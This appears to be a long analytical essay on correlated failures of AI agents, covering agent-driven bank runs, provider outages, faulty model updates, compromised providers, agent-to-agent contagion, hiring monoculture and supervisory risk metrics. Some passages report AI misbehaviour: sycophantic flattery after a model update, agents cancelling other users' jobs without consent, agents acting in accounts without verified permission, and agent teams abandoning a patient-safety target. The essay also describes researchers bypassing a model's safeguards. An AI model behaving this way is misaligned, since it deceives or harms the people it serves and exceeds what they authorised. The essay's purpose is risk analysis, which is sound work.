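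The interest rate case is more unusual because nobody has to doubt the bank for it to begin. Banks make long-term loans with money that customers can withdraw at any time, and they count on most customers not bothering to move it for a slightly better rate. If agents moved the money for them, the withdrawals could force a sound bank to sell assets at a loss, which would give customers good reason to worry.

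Barr added that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that he thought even legitimate agents could accelerate runs and overwhelm traditional safeguards. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report on the speech, lists the protections he called for: verified consent to specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. These apply to one agent at a time, so thousands of agents could satisfy all of them and still withdraw a bank's deposits in a morning, unless the technical limits also restrict how quickly agents can move money.

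The danger is still mostly in the future. Barr noted that few traders yet use generative AI to trade autonomously. In the Fed's latest survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but the worries Reuters lists are cyberattacks, complex AI financing and disappointing AI earnings, not runs by agents. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make such runs unlikely any time soon. The inertia may not last, because a customer only has to overcome it once, to give an agent permission to move money.

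## Failures that start at a shared provider or a shared input

Agents can fail together when something they all depend on goes wrong. Unlike market falls and bank runs, these failures can happen without agents reacting to the effects of one another's actions. A model may become unavailable, an update may change its behaviour, agents may all read the same false information, or an attacker may gain control of a provider. These triggers differ in how fast they act and how much warning a deployer gets.

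### Losing access to a model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using either model. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

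According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, though customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer.

The customers had done nothing to cause this. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A deployer whose agents had passed every test would have lost access to the model along with everyone else.

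The documented harm was modest. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that the suspension interrupted companies using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban. Gartner, a technology research firm, noted that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. The company's other models stayed available, so most customers could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. The episode shows how quickly a model can disappear, but not what happens when thousands of firms lose one they have relied on for a year, or lose all of a provider's models at once.

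Deployers could have foreseen that a government might withdraw the model they depended on, but few seem to have planned for it. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, quotes Marc Warner, who heads the UK AI company Faculty, as saying that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the US could cut off access. Even a well-prepared firm knows mainly about its own dependence. It may have contracts with two model providers without knowing that its payment processor and its data vendor both rely on one of them. Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial surveillance, warns in *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed* that shared dependencies on AI suppliers may be invisible to individual companies. He adds that supervisors could make these dependencies worse by implicitly favouring a small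 set of approved providers.

The European Central Bank raised the same concern in November 2026. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) lists "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the factors that amplify operational risk for firms and public authorities. A special feature in the same issue, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), examines banks and asset managers in more detail. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the research found that AI can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud and a fund that uses the same model to choose shares might have no investments in common. A supervisor comparing their portfolios would then see no link between them,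 but an outage would affect both on the same day. The outage could also harm the bank indirectly if its borrowers' businesses depend on the model.

The research gives less information about the size of this exposure. It cites a Eurostat figure that roughly 20% of EU firms used some form of AI in 2025, compared with about 13.5% a year earlier. That figure covers every kind of AI and does not show how many of those firms would stop working if one provider failed. EconoTimes reports that the paper calls for better data on AI use.

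An outage is usually easier to notice than the other triggers, and an advice agent without its model will normally do nothing rather than sell. This inactivity can still hurt a market in which agents were the main buyers. An outage can also hurt clients if a simple risk rule keeps triggering sales while the model that might have stopped them is offline.

### Updates that reach everyone

The best-known precedent for a faulty update comes from outside AI. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file relied on 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing field, it read memory outside the permitted area. The software ran at the core of the operating system, so this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.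 Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks, and staff had to repair large numbers by hand.

CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because the test files accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to look it up. As a precaution, some customers ran an older version of the software so that others would discover any faults first. This did not help them because the delay applied to new versions of the program, not to configuration files. A customer could have seen the danger beforehand only if it knew that these files bypassed its own controls.

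A faulty AI update may take longer to notice, since the agents keep working. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it so agreeable that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. An advice agent running on such a model might agree with every frightened client who wanted to sell, yet each client's file would contain a polite conversation and an authorised trade.

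Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned in July 2026. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A coding agent that its deployer had tested on Fable 5 might therefore do part of its work on Opus 4.8, and agents at different firms would tend to switch models on the same kinds of request.

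The company made this trade-off deliberately, announced it, and notifies users when it blocks a request. But deployers had little chance to measure the effect on their own agents before the change went live, and any tests they had run in June were out of date. Staying on a fixed version of the model might not have helped, because the filter is a separate system. CrowdStrike's customers had the same problem with configuration files.

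### False inputs and compromised providers

False information can mislead agents even if every model works as its developer intended. On 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered soon after the agency denied the story. AI agents that read the same feed could react as quickly. A deployer knows which sources its agents use and can make them check a second one, but that source may have copied the first. The deployer cannot see how many other firms' agents read the same feed.

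A compromised provider is harder to prepare for. An attacker who controls a model, or the systems that deliver it, could leave its behaviour unchanged until a moment they choose, such as a day when prices are already falling. Tests before then would find nothing wrong. Once the attacker acts, the failure could reach all the provider's customers as fast as their agents make requests.

Saurabh Kohli's simulated market shows how much the provider's size matters. Kohli made agents' forecasts of returns too pessimistic for five days, as a compromised provider or a poisoned news source might. This shock affected only one provider's customers in some runs and every agent in others. He compared each market with an identical one without the shock and measured the largest fall it caused.

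| Source of the fault | Share of agents affected | Peak fall (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest provider in the consumer market | 80% | 105 |
| Largest provider in the enterprise market | 40% | 67 |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 19 |
| Every provider, consumer market shares | 100% | 122 |
| Every provider, ten equal providers | 100% | 128 |

A fault at the dominant consumer provider does more than five times as much damage as the same fault at one of ten equal providers. But when the fault reaches every provider, the damage is almost the same however the agents are divided among them. Mixing providers protects a market from one company's compromised model but not from a false story that misleads all the models. Concentration made little difference to selling on ordinary bad days, but it matters when one provider has a fault because the shock makes all the affected agents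 more pessimistic about the whole market.

More providers also mean more places where a fault can start. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance of such a fault in a year. With ten equal providers, the expected damage is 10 × 1% × 19, or 1.9 basis points a year. In the consumer market it is about 1.4, if faults at the smaller providers do damage in line with the 10% case. In this example, diversity raises the average damage slightly but makes the 105-point fall much rarer. This trade-off is worthwhile if a market can absorb several small falls more easily than one large one, which is usually why people worry about systemic risk.

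Even when every provider was affected, a package of changes to the agents' automatic trading rules reduced the fall from 122 to 64 basis points. The sizes of these falls depend on how pessimistic Kohli made the agents, and he ran only four random seeds per case, so the comparison between rows is more informative than any single figure. He also assumed that a fault at one provider stays there, but two providers that rent computers from the same cloud company could fail together.

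### When agents pass a fault to one another

In Kohli's experiment, the fault reaches each agent directly. A fault can also spread from agent to agent, for example when agents read one another's messages or use one another as tools. How far it goes depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes the fault. In Nagaraj and Lee's model it is

β = c × q

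where c is the average number of connections an agent has and q is the chance that the fault crosses any one of them.

Suppose each agent has ten connections and q is 8%, so β is 0.8. One faulty agent then affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five agents, however large the population. The same arithmetic applies to a loop gain below one.

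If q rises to 12%, β is 1.2, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of unaffected agents. In a large population with random connections, a large outbreak reaches a share S of all agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

This gives 31% of agents at β = 1.2, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. The chance that a fault starting at one random agent spreads this widely is also S, so at β = 1.2 about 69% of faults die out after reaching a few agents. Three faults in a row would die out about a third of the time, and a supervisor who had seen only those three small incidents could easily conclude, wrongly, that the population was safe.

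Mixing models can reduce this kind of spread more than it reduces shared errors. Suppose an attack works on only one of two equally common models. Only half of each affected agent's connections then lead to another vulnerable agent, so β falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the average outbreak stops at 2.5 agents. The benefit would be smaller if agents mostly exchanged messages with others on the same model, or if the attack worked on both models to some extent.

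Another option is to divide the agents into groups that cannot communicate with each other. With ten equal groups and a β of 1.2 within each, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most about 3% of all agents. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this protection assumes a single starting point. An attacker who can start in all ten groups can cause as large an outbreak as in an undivided population.

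They also distinguish faults that exploit a technical weakness from those that spread by persuasion, when a compromised agent sends a plausible request and the recipient accepts it. If persuasion is infectious enough, the two branching ratios add. With 0.7 for technical connections and 0.5 for persuasion, either kind of outbreak would die out on its own, but the combined ratio is 1.2, so an outbreak can keep growing. A security review of only the technical connections would find a ratio of 0.7 and approve this population.

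These results describe very large populations with random connections. In real networks, a few tools or agents that many others consult could let outbreaks start more easily than the average number of connections suggests. The model also gives only the location of the threshold, so it can't establish which side of it any real population is on.

### Why a shared model attracts attackers

In the basic version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, the probability of a common shock does not depend on how many agents share an AI model. They keep this assumption for accidents, such as a bad update, but drop it for deliberate attacks, because attackers choose their targets. If the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents while the cost of the attack stays the same, the risk floor rises as more agents use the AI model.

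If an attack costs $2 million to develop and yields $50 from each agent, it loses money against a model with 10,000 agents, breaks even at 40,000 and makes a profit of $48 million at a million. Dividing the million agents equally among ten unrelated models forces the attacker to develop ten separate attacks. Each costs $2 million and yields $5 million, so the total profit falls to $30 million, but every attack is still profitable. In this example, diversity deters the attacker completely only if no model has more than 40,000 agents.

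The argument depends on attacks not becoming more expensive as the model gains users. A large provider has more money to spend on security, and if that spending raises the cost of an attack in proportion to the number of users, the extra users no longer make the model a better target. Small providers could even be easier to attack.

Better detection may also lead attackers to put more of their effort into harm that nobody can reverse. Nagaraj and Lee find this effect when an attacker has a fixed amount of effort to spend. For example, catching fraudulent payments in time to recall them might make stealing and publishing confidential data relatively more attractive.

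Preventing the compromise avoids this problem, but deployers have too little reason to pay for it. A firm that secures its agents also protects every firm those agents could have passed a fault to, yet it bears the whole cost. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the shortfall in prevention grows in proportion to how far a fault can spread. The population as a whole may remain under-protected even when each firm complies with every rule that applies to it and spends sensibly given its own likely losses.

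## Correlated decisions outside finance

In a market, each agent's actions affect all the others through prices. Most AI agents do work where prices don't link them in this way, such as screening job applicants, preparing medical bills or booking appointments. Their errors can still coincide, and some compete for a person, a budget or an appointment that only one of them can have.

### When a better ranking leads to worse hires

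Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two employers can end up with worse hires by adopting the same, more accurate ranking of candidates. In their model, two firms each hire one person, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own independent ranking or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

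Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. An employer's own ranking is correct half the time and random otherwise, so it puts the outstanding candidate first in 67% of cases. The algorithm's ranking is correct 70% of the time and random otherwise, so it puts her first in 80% of cases.

1. If both employers use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the outstanding one only when the algorithm ranks her last, which happens in 30% × 1/3, or 10%, of cases.
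2. If both use their own rankings, the first employer overlooks her in 33% of cases. The second then chooses between her and one ordinary candidate, and gets this wrong in 25% of cases. Both miss her in 33% × 25%, or 8.3%, of cases.

The less accurate rankings find her more often because the second employer takes a fresh look. Yet neither employer has a reason to keep its own ranking, as its chances of hiring her show:

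| This employer uses | Other employer uses its own ranking | Other employer uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own ranking | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| The algorithm | 54.2% | 45.0% |

Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 45.0% instead of 45.8%. With these numbers, both adopt it and end up worse off only if the algorithm is correct between 60% and 75% of the time. If it were less accurate, they would not both adopt it, and if it were more accurate, adopting it would leave both better off.

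Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list. Second, the employer that hires second must do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the employers' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both would adopt, even though their combined hires would be worse than if each had used its own ranking.

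The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the conditions also hold for three candidates when the errors in candidates' scores are normally distributed. Sharing a ranking makes no difference in Plackett–Luce, another standard model.

The loss may also be small. It was about 4% in one of their examples, and in another example with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) shows that the loss can disappear if the shared algorithm combines many independent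 estimates of each candidate. Employers are therefore worse off because they lose information when they drop their own assessments, and a shared algorithm that kept this information would not harm them in this way.

### The same person rejected everywhere

The average quality of hires does not show what happens to the people employers overlook. Suppose three companies each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent candidates. If they reject different people, everyone still gets an offer. If they all reject the same two, those two get none, although each company's error rate is 20% in both cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain why testing systems one at a time is not enough.

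Researchers call this pattern outcome homogenisation. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured it as

share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

In the example, the expected share is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three companies reject the same two people, the actual share is 20% and the ratio is 25.

These two studies are dated because they tested systems that predate today's language models. The 2022 study found that training systems on the same data usually raised the ratio, but sharing a foundation model did not always do so. Image classifiers adapted from a shared model had a lower ratio than classifiers trained from scratch.

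Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems that recognised emotions, spoken commands or sentiment, using 11 datasets and results from 2020 to 2022. On one set of spoken digits, three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. When one system improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both rivals got wrong, although those items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

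*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real hiring. It uses records of 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and the vendor's models (which were not language models) scored how they played. The models rejected 42% of applications on average. If each rejection had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people with four applications and 0.02% of people with ten would have been rejected every time. The actual figures were 10% and 4%.

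This comparison is rough, because people who apply often may aim for more selective jobs. But the actual rates also exceeded a baseline that used each position's own rejection rate. One likely reason is that the vendor reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at many employers, even if each used a different model.

The researchers had the vendor's models score 939 applicants for every position, and every applicant passed at least 52 of the 495 models. But if applicants applied only for jobs that people like them apply for, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

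Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each picked a quarter at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them were probably poor candidates. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter.

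Another version looked at jobs instead of interviews. Thirty firms had one vacancy each and 60 people applied, so half of them found work however the firms ranked them. A shared model gave firms the worst hires, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. But the people hired got jobs they liked better, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. Firms did best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their greater similarity. A shared model also made it less useful to apply to many firms. Sending 30 applications instead of one made applicants about seven times as likely to get a job when firms chose at random, but only twice as likely when firms shared a model.

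In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open-weight models choose between pairs of invented job applicants in 76 occupations, varying one applicant's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. All ten models rejected the same applicant in 5.6% of cases before developers tuned them to follow instructions, and in 17.3% afterward. After tuning, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups.

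Tuning also made the models better at matching skills to vacancies, so part of the increase comes from the models agreeing about weaker candidates. But the tuned models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants than the untuned versions, and this shift appeared in eight of the ten models. Fortier and colleagues' study of metaphors found that tuning rarely adds new habits, but here it apparently added one to models from several rival developers. The models were fairly small, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest ones.

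### Agents on both sides of a medical bill

In hiring, one employer's rejection does not force the next to reject the same person, but in medical billing, agents may respond to one another more strongly. Ross and colleagues sketch how this could happen, using a model but no data. Hospitals and doctors use agents that document treatment and choose billing codes to maximise payment, while insurers use agents that look for reasons to pay less. The general level of billing, relative to the care patients received, corresponds to the price in a financial market.

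Agents on the same side may share habits, such as a learned association between certain diagnosis codes and higher payments. Their errors then push billing in the same direction instead of canceling out. Each side also learns from the other. If billing agents exploit an ambiguous rule, insurers' agents receive more inflated claims and learn to deny more of them, which changes what the billing agents learn next.

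Suppose the billing agents inflate every claim by 10% and the insurers' agents cut every claim by 9%. A hospital bills $110 for a $100 treatment and receives about $100, so average payments look right. But a clinic that bills honestly receives $91, and both sides pay for the disputes. Offsetting errors like these would do little harm in a market, because the price would still be correct.

This loop is probably much slower than one in a market, because the agents respond only after developers retrain or adjust them. Nobody has estimated its gain, and Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the correlations they found in trading exist in other fields.

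### Agents that share a budget or a calendar

Agents also affect one another when they draw on the same limited resource. Charging by use would ration it, but colleagues who share a computing budget usually don't pay for what they use. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other.

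| Shared resource and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget, % of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for releasing code, % of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar, % of urgent patients booked in time and displaced patients rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
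| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

The reasons differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a supervisor who looked only at total output would have approved of it. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading a message about what somebody needed.

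Simple rules removed much of the gap between separate agents and a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% in an unchanged rerun. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success at the clinic from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate agents therefore don't always have to do worse. But the remedy differed between the two settings, and there may be nobody who can impose one when the agents belong to unrelated users.

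These experiments do not show whether teams of different models would have done better. A test in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closer to isolating a shared reaction. Groups of nine agents had to decide where to send their requests, and every agent in a group saw the same random number. With one model, Sol, 17 of 24 groups sent every request to the same place and completed six jobs, as they had without a number. In the other seven groups, nearly all the agents sent their requests elsewhere, and each group completed only two to four jobs. A common input was enough to move these agents together, without any price or message connecting them.

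### When nobody checks the whole

Even agents that work for one user towards one goal can fail together. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did, but behaved less ethically or safely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

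In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The agents could not meet both goals, so the experiment measured which one they gave up.

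A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent on the same model, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about 1 with the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

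Each programmer had to write one module. Teams ran the finished software on patient data less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix missed cases when they noticed them. Some agents ignored the problem or left it to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across all models, the gap between teams and single agents was 24 points. It shrank to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

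This evidence is only suggestive, because an AI model labelled the behaviour knowing how each run had ended, the link was weaker in the news task, and all the agents were Claude models. The results of the attempted remedies still support the explanation. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file, and to give the team a written safety specification.

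### Which channels appear, and where the analogy fails

The table applies the four channels from the financial examples to these settings.

| Setting | Shared errors | Herding in the strict sense | Feedback | Shared point of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Measured | No evidence | Weak, as each hire removes a candidate | Present, as many employers use one vendor |
| Medical billing | Assumed | Not modelled | Assumed, between the two sides | Not modelled |
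| Shared resources | Seen in the random-number test | Not tested | Agents use up what others need | The resource itself |
| Teams with one goal | Not measured separately | Not tested | Not measured | Not tested |

Diffusion of responsibility does not fit any of the four. In the financial models, it most resembles the shortfall in prevention, where each firm does only part of the work of protecting the others. But those firms save money by doing less, whereas the programmers were mostly keeping to their assignments. Making firms pay for the harm they cause would address the shortfall in prevention but might do nothing about diffusion of responsibility.

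The analogy with finance is also weaker where one person's gain cannot offset another's loss. An investor can hold many shares, so a rise in one can offset a fall in another. An applicant rejected by ten employers gains nothing when the same ten make offers to somebody else. The variance of an average is therefore a suitable measure of risk for a portfolio, but it does not measure the harm in hiring.

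Trading cannot correct these harms either. When a crowd sells a share too cheaply, a buyer who disagrees can profit, and the purchase pushes the price back up. An employer can likewise gain by hiring someone others overlooked, but in the example with three candidates, an employer that abandoned the shared algorithm would lower its chance of hiring the best candidate from 45.0% to 40.8%. Nobody can profit by correcting a missed case of sepsis, and money cannot reverse a death that results.

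Without a price, there is also no mechanism to turn a shared error into a crash. Employers that all reject the same people create a systematic risk, but the labour market still fills its vacancies. Because the harm builds up one applicant at a time, it may never cause a crisis that would alert a supervisor.

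## What a supervisor could measure

Supervisors therefore have to look for shared failures before a crisis reveals them. Few financial authorities do so yet. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports 28 responses to a survey of national authorities and one international body. Most respondents collected data on how firms use AI, but only a few collected any on whether AI makes firms act alike. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. Cecchetti and colleagues rank the difficulty of monitoring first among 11 features of AI that can add to systemic risk.

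### Who depends on whom

The simplest measure is a register of the agents each firm runs, the model behind each one, and what would stop if that model became unavailable. Banks file similar reports on their large exposures, and a supervisor can use them to add up what the whole system would lose if one borrower failed.

A dependency map extends the register to suppliers' suppliers. For each provider j, it gives

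share of the system that stops if j fails = Σ wᵢ · dᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the weight of firm i, and dᵢⱼ is 1 if the firm's critical services need provider j, directly or through another supplier, and 0 if they do not. Suppose four of ten equal-sized banks use provider A, three use provider B, and three buy fraud detection from a software vendor. On the banks' own contracts, the largest supplier serves 40% of the system and the Herfindahl index is 0.34. If the vendor's product runs on A, the true figures are 70% and 0.58.

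Banks often cannot report such indirect links. Model providers and cloud companies could fill many of the gaps because they know who their customers are, but authorities' surveys generally leave these companies out. Cecchetti and colleagues note that AI providers are outside the remit of EU macroprudential authorities. Adrian wants central banks and supervisors to map AI dependencies across the whole system.

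Some of the best public data come from a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board summarises. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all providers firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Foundation models accounted for 17% of AI uses, and firms rated only 12% of those uses as highly material.

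Such ratings may be too reassuring because each firm considers only its own situation. A bank may rate a model as replaceable because a rival provider could take over the work, but the rival may not have the capacity if all the first provider's customers switch at once. Definitions also vary. Some firms report a purchased model they have modified as a third party's, while others report it as their own.

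A Herfindahl index based on this kind of data is the expected share of agents that a fault would reach if it started at the provider of a randomly chosen agent. With the shares Saurabh Kohli used, that is 66% in the consumer market and 28% in the enterprise market.

Bank regulators combine several measures of importance into one score. The Basel Committee calculates a bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks in each of five categories: size, links to other institutions, lack of substitutes, complexity and cross-border activity. It averages the five shares and multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 2% of the total in every category scores 200, and any bank that scores 130 or more is classified as globally important.

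The score transfers fairly well to model providers. Size could be measured by the number of decisions that run on a provider's models, and lack of substitutes by the number of critical services with no tested replacement. The threshold does not transfer, since five equal providers would each score 2,000. The score also doesn't show whether different providers' models make the same mistakes, since ten equal providers would each score 1,000 either way. It is useless for single agents because each one's share is close to zero.

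### How alike the agents are

A correlation audit gives different models the same questions and measures how often they fail together. Anyone who can query the models can run one. Tieman and Markou calculate, for each pair of models,

cases where both give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one is wrong

Each model answered every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for each pair of models and captures mistakes that a model makes only some of the time. The measure is the product of two rates: how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. For example, if at least one model is wrong in 100 cases, both are wrong in 50 of those, and they give the same wrong answer in 30, the measure is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

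A supervisor may need to know the two factors separately. A backup agent doesn't help when both agents fail, even if they make different mistakes, so the 0.5 matters more. Two trading agents that misjudge a share's value in opposite directions offset each other, so the 0.6 matters for them too.

Bank supervisors run a similar exercise when they give banks the same hypothetical portfolio and compare the risk that each bank's model calculates. They usually worry that the results vary too much, whereas a supervisor auditing AI agents looks for results that are too similar.

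To audit deployed agents and not only the models they are built on, a supervisor would need firms to run the test on their own agents or give the supervisor access to them.

Audits often report an effective number, but different measures go by that name. To choose varied teams of models, Tieman and Markou use the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct members a group has, not how well their errors average out. It comes from the eigenvalues λ of the table of similarities between agents, after dividing the table by the number of agents:

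Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For five agents with a similarity of 0.5 between every pair, the Vendi score is 3.4. If 0.5 is also the correlation between their errors, the effective number in the sense used so far is only 1.7. For 10,000 agents with both values at 0.3, the Vendi score is about 1,160 and the effective number is about 3.3. The Vendi score keeps rising because every new agent adds some small difference, but these differences do not reduce the shared error. A supervisor who mistook the Vendi score for the effective number would think the population far safer than it is.

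Once agents are in use, daily failure counts may be enough to estimate the effective number. If all agents do comparable work, then

effective number = N × (variance of the daily count if agents were independent) / (actual variance)

In the earlier example of 10,000 agents that each fail 1% of the time, the variance in failures is about 240 times as large as for independent agents, so the effective number of independent agents is about 41. Deployers hold the data, but they may not learn for months which decisions were wrong. A record of a few months without many simultaneous failures will also make the agents look more independent than they are.

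### Measuring joint losses

Two well-known measures of systemic risk use banks' losses directly. Both build on value at risk, which is the loss that a bank or a market exceeds on only a small share of days, such as 1%. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011), in *CoVaR*, wanted to capture how distress at one institution goes along with losses across the system, as happened in 2007–09. (This is the same Adrian who now works at the IMF.) Their measure is

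ΔCoVaR = system's value at risk when the bank is in distress − system's value at risk when the bank is in its median state

Adrian and Brunnermeier report that a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, calculated for the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR observed during the financial crisis.

For agents, ΔCoVaR can be measured in failures instead of losses. Among the same 10,000 agents, with a latent correlation of 0.2, about 730 fail on the worst day in a hundred if one particular agent works properly, and about 1,710 if that agent fails. Its ΔCoVaR is therefore about 980 failures, compared with one if the agents were independent.

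ΔCoVaR is useful for a herd because even a tiny agent's failure can indicate a fault in something the agents share. But it does not measure cause. Switching that agent off would prevent one failure, not 980, so ΔCoVaR would be a poor basis for charging its deployer.

*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) uses marginal expected shortfall, which is a bank's average loss on the days when the whole system does worst, for example the worst 5%. Suppose 80% of a fleet of agents runs on one model with the risks in Nagaraj and Lee's example, and the rest run on unrelated models that suffer no common shock.

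| Agents | Average harm on all days | Average harm on the fleet's worst 5% of days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the shared model (80%) | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| On other models (20%) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Whole fleet | 0.174 | 0.63 |

The right-hand column shows that nearly all the risk of a very bad day comes from the shared model, although the two groups look almost equally safe on average. The groups' figures, weighted by size, add up to the fleet's, so a supervisor could use them to divide responsibility.

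Acharya and colleagues then combine marginal expected shortfall with a bank's leverage to measure systemic expected shortfall, the bank's tendency to be short of capital when the whole system is. This measure does not apply directly to AI agents, because they have neither capital nor debts.

### What could replace market prices

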